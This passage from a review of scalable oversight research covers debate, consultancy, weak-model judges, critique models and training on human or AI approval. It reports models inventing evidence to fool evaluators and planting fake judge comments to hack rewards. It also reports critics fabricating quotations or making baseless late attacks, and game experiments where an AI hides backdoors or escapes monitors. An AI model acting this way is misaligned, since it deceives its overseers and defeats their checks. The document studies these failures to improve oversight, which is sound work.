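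Access to quotations explains more of the difference in results. In Parrish's experiments, judges in the comparison arm already had the extracts and at most a few minutes with the story, so the experiments measured what arguments add to evidence. In the experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams, judges had no evidence until someone quoted it. Khan's team also tested arguments and quotations separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Arguments without quotations made it less accurate than a normal debate did, because the dishonest side could invent things more easily. Quotations without arguments made it much more accurate. So the arguments reduced accuracy on balance, at least with a model as judge, and Parrish's results with people point in the same direction.

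But judges need more than someone to quote the story. Michael's human consultants quoted slightly more per round than the debaters did, and their judges still did worse. A dishonest consultant can quote a lot of text and omit the one passage that matters, but in a debate the opponent will quote it. When judges can't read the source, this may be the main way debate helps them. It would also help explain the modest scores in Carro's experiment, where the judges had two conflicting accounts and no software-verified quotations.

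The comparison arm matters at least as much. Figures published by Rahman's and Carro's teams are detailed enough to work out how often judges changed their minds in each direction:

| | Wrong answers that judges corrected | Right answers that judges gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
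| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Fewer judges abandoned right answers in debate than in consultancy, but debate did not correct more wrong answers. Judges abandoned right answers so often in consultancy largely because the experimenters had told half the consultants to argue for a wrong answer. In Rahman's experiment, judges were right 84% of the time after talking to a consultant arguing for the right answer, and 37% of the time after talking to one arguing for the wrong answer.

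These two figures allow a rough estimate of how open consultancy would have compared. If a consultant that chooses its own answer is right with probability $p$, and judges react as they did in the experiment, their expected accuracy is

$$0.84\,p + 0.37\,(1-p).$$

This equals debate's 70% when $p$ is about 0.7. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79%. Rahman and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o would have chosen correctly, but it had the reference sources, so it would probably have been right more than 70% of the time. For Michael's human consultants, the break-even point by the same calculation is about 86%, below the estimated accuracy of people who had read the story. On these tasks, open consultancy could well have matched or beaten debate.

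The estimate assumes a consultant that tries to answer correctly. If a hostile model chose the wrong answer every time, Rahman's judges would score 37% with consultancy. With debate they scored 70%, even though one side always argued for the wrong answer. So the case for debate is strongest when nobody knows whether the model is honest, provided at least one debater tries to expose the other.

### Arguments too large to refute

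All these experiments used questions on which a good debater can find the flaw in a false argument, which isn't always possible. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several problems by changing the rules, but found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that no one can locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution.

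Suppose the case for a false answer has 200 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step fails, and each one looks 99.5% likely to be right. If the rules allow a challenge to only one step, the honest debater has a 1 in 200 chance of choosing the flawed one. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because an honest case for a true answer might also have 200 steps and look the same. In the prime-counting example, the opponent was strong enough to know which half contained the false count. Here, perhaps neither debater knows where the error is, so splitting the argument into smaller pieces doesn't help.

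Requiring shorter arguments doesn't solve the problem either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short calculation that only another AI could check. The same calculation might be too long for the AI to produce if it were written out in steps that a person could check. A debate therefore has to explore a small part of the long version, so an error elsewhere in it could go unnoticed.

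Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover must then pick one of them and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the 200-step example, the estimator can rate every step as slightly less than certain. Those small doubts add up to serious doubt about the conclusion, and a prover that can't locate the error can't show that any particular rating is wrong.

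They prove that an honest debater can win under this protocol with about as much computation as the opponent uses, provided the argument is stable, which roughly means that very slight changes in the probabilities don't change its conclusion. If the only known argument for a true answer is a chain of 200 steps that all have to hold, the same small doubts count against it too. The protocol therefore makes it harder to win with a false argument, but it may also make some true answers impossible to defend. The theorem also assumes that the judge decides the final small claim correctly, and whether people can do that has to be tested experimentally.

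The human experiments so far provide little evidence of how serious the problem is. A QuALITY story is short enough that a debater who has read it can usually find the line that contradicts a false claim. Carro's debaters had 100 words per turn, too few for a 200-step argument. Michael and colleagues also warn that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked strategies that would defeat debate, in which case the judges' 84% accuracy partly reflects the debaters' mistakes.

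## Can a weaker model stand in for the non-expert?

Experiments with human judges are slow, and most collect too few judgments to compare more than two or three protocols. Researchers therefore often use artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker model replaces the non-expert human, to try many protocols quickly. But weak models and people fail as judges in different ways, so a result with a model judge may not hold for people and needs to be tested with them.

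### What the substitution gains and loses

A weaker model replaces the non-expert overseer, while the stronger model and the answer key keep their roles. Researchers can use a smaller model or restrict the text the overseer receives. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones about exam questions, or a model that can process only a few pages might send questions to one that has been given the whole book.

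A human judge can take tens of minutes on one question, and recruiting and briefing judges usually takes weeks. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who gave about 5,100 verdicts. At 20 minutes per verdict, that is about 1,700 hours of work. With a model judge, running a new variant of the experiment takes a few hours. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million model calls in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

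Making more model calls doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from using a limited number of questions. Kenton's team drew 128 questions from each of nine tasks, so a score of 75% on one task has a standard error of 3.8 points. Comparing protocols on the same questions removes some of this noise.

Replacing the non-expert with a weaker model also widens the choice of tasks, because researchers can use any task the weaker model fails, even if most adults find it easy. The weaker model must still be good enough to ask sensible questions or follow an argument.

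Replacing the non-expert with a weaker model deprives experimenters of practice with people, who misread instructions, get bored and need to be paid. More seriously, it removes the conflict between what the overseer wants and what the model does. Two chatbots with similar training may differ only in ability, in which case the weaker one does best by deferring to the stronger. Experimenters can add a conflict by telling one model to defend a wrong answer, as in debate, but this favours adversarial protocols.

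Another objection is that judging between two fixed answers leaves out the problem of conveying what a person wants. An experiment could include that problem by giving the small model a private goal and testing whether the large model serves it.

### Weak judges on nine tasks

Kenton's team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model. All four models are now well behind the best available, but no earlier experiment had compared debate across so many kinds of capability gap between debater and judge.

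On the three information-gap tasks, where the judge could not see the source text, debate made every judge except Gemma more accurate than it was alone. But every judge did even better when it read the text itself.

Nothing was hidden from the judge on five tasks, including MMLU, school mathematics and logic puzzles, and the results were mixed. Debate helped GPT-3.5 ($p = 0.037$) but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro ($p = 0.1$). Gemma did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. On the ninth task, which combined text and images, debate made no significant difference. As in the human experiments, the clearest gains came on tasks where the judge could not see the evidence.

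When answers were assigned, debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. The team also compared open consultancy with *open debate*, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other must oppose it. The stronger model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the questions with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. Judges were much better at noticing wrong choices in open debate than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more right ones. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the hidden-text questions.

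The team also read 24 debates that its strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Many people could probably have followed these corrections.

### Oversight as a rated game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer, the "Guard", and an adversary, the "Houdini", and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

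$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model received two ratings per game, one for each role. The researchers compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off when it can't play any better. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game.

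They then ran four games. In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify the player secretly eliminating them. In *Debate*, the Guard judges between two Houdinis. In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a fault in a program, and the Guard must spot it. In *Wargames*, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

The main estimates are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose that each point of general rating adds one point to either side's rating in the game, and that the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. If Guards and Houdinis of equal general rating are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the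 time and both succeed 6% of the time, so the extra step lowers the chance of overall success. If Guards instead have a 400-point advantage in the game, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps both succeed 58% of the time.

With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates at a general gap of 400 points were:

| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
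|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because its success rate levels off at about 50% as the gap widens further, and a judge who tosses a coin also wins half the time. In a shorter online account, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team writes that success falls quickly to zero at gaps beyond about 1,000 points. This must refer to the other three games.

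These figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The 400-point estimates assume that the fitted lines continue and that neither side's skill levels off.

The slopes can also be misleading. Stronger Houdinis won more often at Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked. The Guards caught working backdoors from strong and weak models about equally often. Engels and colleagues also told the models to deceive, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would behave if it were really trying to escape. Still, the games show that general ability can favour either side, depending on the task.

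### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested much newer models on tasks where the judge could see everything. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Tests determine whether a program is correct, and a puzzle answer has to match the correct grid exactly.

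In this form of debate, a stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it. Another copy of that model acts as critic and is free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, used the same proposer but no critic.

The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives no credit for accepting everything. For the correct answers, let $TP$ be the number the judge accepts, $FN$ the number it rejects, and $FP$ the number of incorrect answers it accepts by mistake. Then

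$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The same formula, with the roles of accepting and rejecting swapped, gives a score for incorrect answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 70% accurate. But its $F_1$ is 82% on correct answers and zero on incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

Debate beat open consultancy on three of the five pairings:

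| Stronger model and judge | Task | Each model's solve rate alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
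| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about the same share of right answers as before. If the verdicts will be used to train a model, reducing false acceptances is more useful than reducing false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards bad work.

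Two things separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the successful judges had done some checking of their own in at least 91% of debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it also heard from a critic.

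A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap to debate on the programming problems.

Elasky and colleagues warn that, with five pairings, their explanation is only a well-supported hypothesis within this set of models. They also can't fully separate it from general capability, since the pairings that benefited were the most capable ones. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the two unsuccessful ones, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone.

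The successful judges did check the critic's verdicts, but they scored within 3 points of the critic, so using its verdicts alone would have worked about as well overall. This matters if the critic might be dishonest, because in these experiments it was free to give its own answer.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* also uses a weak model in place of a person, but doesn't try to help it judge better. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The aim is for the larger model to do better than its labels, whereas an oversight protocol tries to improve the labels. The two approaches could be combined by using the verdicts from a debate as the labels.

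A strong model can outperform the weak model whose labels it is trained on because it may already understand the task. Suppose the weak model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and makes scattered mistakes. The strong model can already recognise a favourable review, so it mainly needs the labels to learn which distinction to use. But if the weak model labels every sarcastic review as favourable, the strong model may learn to do the same.

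On language tasks, GPT-4 was trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the task closest to the judgments that alignment depends on. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same teacher, though training through a chain of intermediate models helped.

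Burns's team gives two reasons why people may be harder to learn from than weak models. First, a future model will probably know human thinking well, so it may easily predict what a person would say and imitate the person's mistakes. In these experiments, the larger students were less likely to copy the teacher's errors, but that teacher was a small model. Second, people had already written about these tasks in the training text, so the strong models had seen human-level answers. Knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out.

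Later work tries to use the weak labels more carefully. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that the model need not rely on weak labels for those. With a small Qwen model as the teacher, this raised the share recovered from 21% to 45% on one set of commonsense reading questions and from 59% to 71% on science questions. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful weak labels for training on biological reasoning. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the student's error, which depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. It also warns that training for too long makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

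The highest share, 0.97, comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better training methods, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agents reached it in five days, for about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning known methods.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit answers for scoring without limit, which nobody could do with a superhuman system. The best method carried over to mathematics and code, and a second one only to mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

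### Overseers with known flaws

Researchers can also write the overseer as a short program and choose its flaw. One experiment did this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses the words closest in meaning to the clue until it picks a forbidden one. The score is the number of good words it picks before that.

A careful overseer compares the clue with every good and forbidden word. A lazy one skips good words, and a negligent one skips forbidden words. If the clue-giver has to list the words it is aiming for, the lazy overseer doesn't have to search for them. If a critic also names the forbidden word most likely to spoil the clue, the negligent overseer doesn't have to find it. Each remedy fully corrected the flaw it targeted, but only because the rules of the game guarantee it. Neither helped an overseer whose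 comparisons were biased.

The more informative part was a reward for fooling the overseer:

$$R = R_o + \alpha\,(R_o - R_r).$$

Here $R_o$ is the flawed overseer's score, $R_r$ is the score from an overseer without the flaw, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training rewards the difference. When the overseer ignored one of the four forbidden words and had no help, $\alpha = 0.375$ cut the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's own score by only 0.05. When the clue-giver had to list its targets, the researchers needed both a worse flaw and a stronger incentive to produce even a smaller loss. An artificial overseer has the advantage that experimenters can adjust its flaws in this way, which they can't do with a human. But a person's flaws are not known in advance, and one person may have several at once.

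### How far the results apply to people

Model judges have their own biases. Kenton's judges often chose an answer because of its position, and more so in debate than in other protocols. The Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its ability would suggest, perhaps because they were biased towards the style of their own model family. Randomising the answer order balances out the first bias, and using judges from several developers would help with the second.

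Human overseers have partly different problems from model judges. Recchia's participants grew more confident in wrong answers as they researched them, and they may have come to trust the model over several weeks. A model judge that starts each question afresh can't build up trust that way, and it doesn't get tired or bored. The gpt-oss judge did stop checking once a critic had responded, which looks like deference, but the cause may be quite different in a person.

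Laypeople and weaker models also differ in background knowledge. A layperson may reason well but lack the facts, while a small model may have been trained on text about every subject in the test and still fail at a short chain of logic. Help that supplies facts should therefore benefit the person more. Consistent with this, Carro found that people improved after debates that made some weaker models less accurate, so a protocol that fails with a model judge may still work with people.

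A weak model may also share the strong model's blind spots, since developers train both on much the same text. Suppose the strong model is wrong on 20% of two-option questions, and the weak model acting as judge is wrong on 40% when it answers alone. The judge would initially favor the wrong answer on 40% of the strong model's mistakes if their errors were unrelated, and on all of them if the errors overlapped completely. In every pairing that Elasky's team tested, the judge and the stronger model came from the same developer, and the proposer and critic were the same model, so a mistake that all three were prone to could have gone unnoticed.

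If people share fewer of the strong model's errors than a weak model does, using the weak model in their place would make human oversight look harder than it is. But models also learn common misconceptions from human writing, so people share some of their errors too. Similar training might also make the strong model's arguments easier for a weak model to follow than for a person, which would make human oversight look easier than it is. Researchers could measure the overlap in errors by having people and weak models answer the same questions on their own and comparing their mistakes with the strong model's.

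Findings about the stronger model carry over best to human judges, because they don't depend on who judges. If a critic is no better than laypeople at spotting wrong programs, its verdict is unlikely to help them much, and researchers can check this before recruiting for a full experiment. Some rankings of protocols also have support from both model and human judges, such as debate's advantage over consultancy with assigned answers when the judge can't see the text. The size of a gain, the judge's confidence and the rate of checking depend on the judge, so researchers need to measure them again with people. They also need to do this for Engels's curves, because a person has no Chatbot Arena rating.

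Sometimes the weaker model is the intended overseer, not a stand-in for a non-expert. Developers already use models to grade other models during training, and Elasky's team designed its experiment with that use in mind. Its results are direct evidence for a developer choosing how a weak model should grade a stronger one, at least on code and puzzles with checkable answers.

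## Do the results hold for open-ended work and for training?

Most of the experiments so far asked overseers to choose between fixed answers and left the model unchanged. Real work rarely comes with a list of answers, so someone reviewing a summary or a program has to notice what is wrong or missing without knowing whether anything is. In Cotra's proposal, the non-experts also train the model on their judgements, which rewards it for outputs they approve of.

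Training on an overseer's verdicts changes which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 50 careless errors and 50 subtle ones, and the overseer catches 90% of the careless errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 50. If training removes those 50, then 5 careless errors and 45 subtle ones remain, and the same overseer would catch only about 9 of them (18%). An experiment that doesn't train the model would measure only the 50% catch rate. Training may also add new errors that the overseer finds convincing.

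### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries that cover one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

Paid reviewers wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, with no time limit. In half of the conditions they also saw eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help they wrote about 50% more criticisms. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without help.

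But reviewers who accepted whatever the model suggested would also have made more criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and describe that flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted ones. With help, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

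The model's critiques did help, but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiment also didn't have much of a capability gap, since people could do the task in about ten minutes and human critiques were more helpful than the model's. The model's critiques probably made up for reviewers' lack of attention more than their lack of knowledge.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't describe. The researchers chose between two summaries the model had written, using two methods. In the first, the model rated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism.

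The model's ratings picked better summaries than its critiques did, and this advantage was about the same in small and large models. The ratings therefore reflected something the critiques left out, which could be a real flaw that the model failed to explain, or a clue such as writing style that nobody could point to as a flaw. Ratings also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Where ratings do better, an overseer who relies on critiques misses part of what the model can detect.

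### Critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one, then used RLHF to train CriticGPT to find such bugs. Planting bugs gives researchers a ground truth even when few reviewers could have found the bug.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a review and could run the code and consult manuals. This is only partly a sandwiching experiment, because the overseers were experienced programmers. The results don't show whether someone who can't program could use the critiques.

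CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with natural errors. The natural errors were probably easier for the human reviewers, because people had already caught them once.

CriticGPT also reported more trivial or non-existent bugs than people did. Longer lists of alleged bugs contained more real bugs but also more false alarms. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. Filtering a model's criticisms this way is useful oversight if reviewers can tell the good ones from the bad.

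McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from CriticGPT selecting which answers to recheck. There was also no answer key for checking how many of the problems were real.

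OpenAI has since adopted an automated reviewer for AI-written code for everyday use, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reported that it reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (ZenML, 2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the company accepted missing some bugs to limit false alarms, and that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments.

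These figures measure whether skilled developers accept the reviewer's comments, so they don't count bugs that both the reviewer and the developers miss. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models might learn to game its checks.

### A website as a series of small choices

Zhou and colleagues applied the sandwich design to a task with no fixed answers. A user asks in one sentence for a website, such as a recipe-sharing platform, and a model writes a requirements document describing what the site should do. The researchers graded this document because it is much easier to judge than the finished code.

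Their method turns the job into a tree of small choices, starting with five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements, business rules and user experience. Under each branch, the system asks about one feature at a time. The user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarises the answer and revises the remaining questions. For example, a user who doesn't want comments on recipes might not have to decide who moderates them. When no questions remain, the model writes the document from the recorded preferences.

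For the target documents, Zhou and colleagues collected information about real websites and had language models turn it into requirements. They then split each target into separate requirements and scored a new document by the share it satisfied. They compared the tree with free conversation and with coding tools that wrote the document straight from the first request. The average scores on 37 test cases were:

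| Model | No conversation | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement that the researchers highlight is Gemini's rise from 0.359 to 0.554. But Gemini scored lower with free conversation than with no conversation. Compared with no conversation, the tree improved Gemini's score by 19% and Claude's by less than 4%.

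The GPT-5 figures are also inconsistent. The overall score rose by 0.167 over free conversation, but none of the five parts of the document improved by more than 0.128. That can't happen if the overall score covers the same requirements as the parts. A plain average of the five parts rises from 0.569 to 0.670, which is still a clear improvement. Another weakness is that the score doesn't penalise unwanted features, so a document could score higher by including more of everything.

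DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played most of the non-expert users, with the target document as its guide to what the user wanted. Another model did most of the grading. Real users often don't know what they want until they see the options, and they get tired of answering questions. The task also covers only part of oversight, because it tests whether users can convey what they want but not whether they would notice a serious fault in work they don't understand.

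The checks with people were small. One hired non-expert used the tree with GPT-5 on 10 cases, working from given requirements. Scores rose as they answered more questions, but the tree wasn't compared with another method. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from some of the documents. The model grader gave 0.338 to sites built without interaction and 0.656 to those built with the tree. Human judges, who scored only the sites that ran, also rated the tree sites higher and gave those built without interaction 0.453.

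Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask the questions, penalising it when users answered "don't care". Feedback from the simulated users raised the average score from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on the target document raised it to 0.559. The non-expert feedback alone therefore produced a little over a quarter of the total improvement. This is close to the comparison Cotra wanted, between training with and without expert judgement, but with models in place of people.

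### Training on human approval

The experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can make people accept more wrong outputs. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such stories and one that imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users.

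In a pilot on programs, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Each task had 250 questions.

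| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on story arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, which would give a wrong verdict half the time. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes allowed for each reading question and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

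The trained models invented more believable evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on running tests, which some wrong programs passed.

Another result raises doubts about experiments with planted flaws. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on errors that arose from training on approval. Reviewers who can find the planted flaws in the OpenAI experiments might have the same trouble with errors that survive training, since those tend to be errors reviewers miss.

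Wen's evaluators had no critic or debater to help them, so the experiment shows how badly unaided oversight can fail under training but doesn't test whether a better protocol would prevent that failure. Using a model as the judge doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chenyu Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that model judges without a reference answer score answers on plausibility, and that a model in training learns to exploit this.

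### Training with debate

Debate might help here because it rewards a second model for exposing convincing errors. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts. The only reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's side, so the training didn't need correct answers.

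Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no similar gain. The judge was nearly as accurate when it read two consultants, one for each answer, as when it read a debate, but training the consultants further didn't improve its accuracy. The experimenters assigned the answers, so the result doesn't show whether debate training would make a model choose better answers itself.

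Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the rater's mistakes instead of doing the task well. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether each solution reached the right answer. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution.

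Without the critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model learned to insert comments into its solutions that posed as remarks by the judge or an opponent. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap:

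$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%.$$

The two-point gain is small, but the comparison probably understates the practical benefit, because the researchers needed the answer key to find each peak. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop the training that used only the judge, and could easily end up with a much worse model.

The result also depended on keeping critiques short, with limits of 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to object almost every time, because only objections earned reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then restored most of the lost accuracy.

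In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Saunders and colleagues had found a gap between what a model can detect and what it puts into words. This test showed a further gap between what the model could detect and what it could get a weaker judge to believe.

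In another experiment from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, debate training again made the solver better at mathematics. But this time the critic learned to make harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In one version, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct and attacked it only in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

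Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the other experiment's easier problems, most of which its model could solve before training. But their own runs without a word limit had a similar result, and they think an unrestricted critic will usually learn to exploit the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou had even less success with a version of the prover-estimator protocol on questions about long texts. Their trained models consistently exploited the estimator or said nothing informative.

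Debate can slow reward hacking, but it also adds a critic that can be rewarded for misleading the judge. All of these judges were models, and a critic trained against people might learn to exploit different weaknesses, such as impatience or trust in a confident tone.

### What a full test would need

No experiment described here combines all the parts of Cotra's proposal, although researchers have tried most of them separately.

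| Part of a full test | Closest experiment | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended work that non-experts can't do unaided | Zhou and colleagues | Human overseers, apart from one person on 10 cases, and expert graders |
| Non-expert people using an oversight protocol | The chat and debate experiments | Open-ended work, and any training on the verdicts |
| Training on non-experts' judgements, with people checking the result | Wen and colleagues | An oversight protocol, and evaluators who lacked knowledge rather than time |
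| A comparison with training on correct judgements | Kenton and colleagues | Human judges and open-ended work |
| Success on a new subject at the first attempt | None of these | A method fixed in advance, with no expert feedback along the way |

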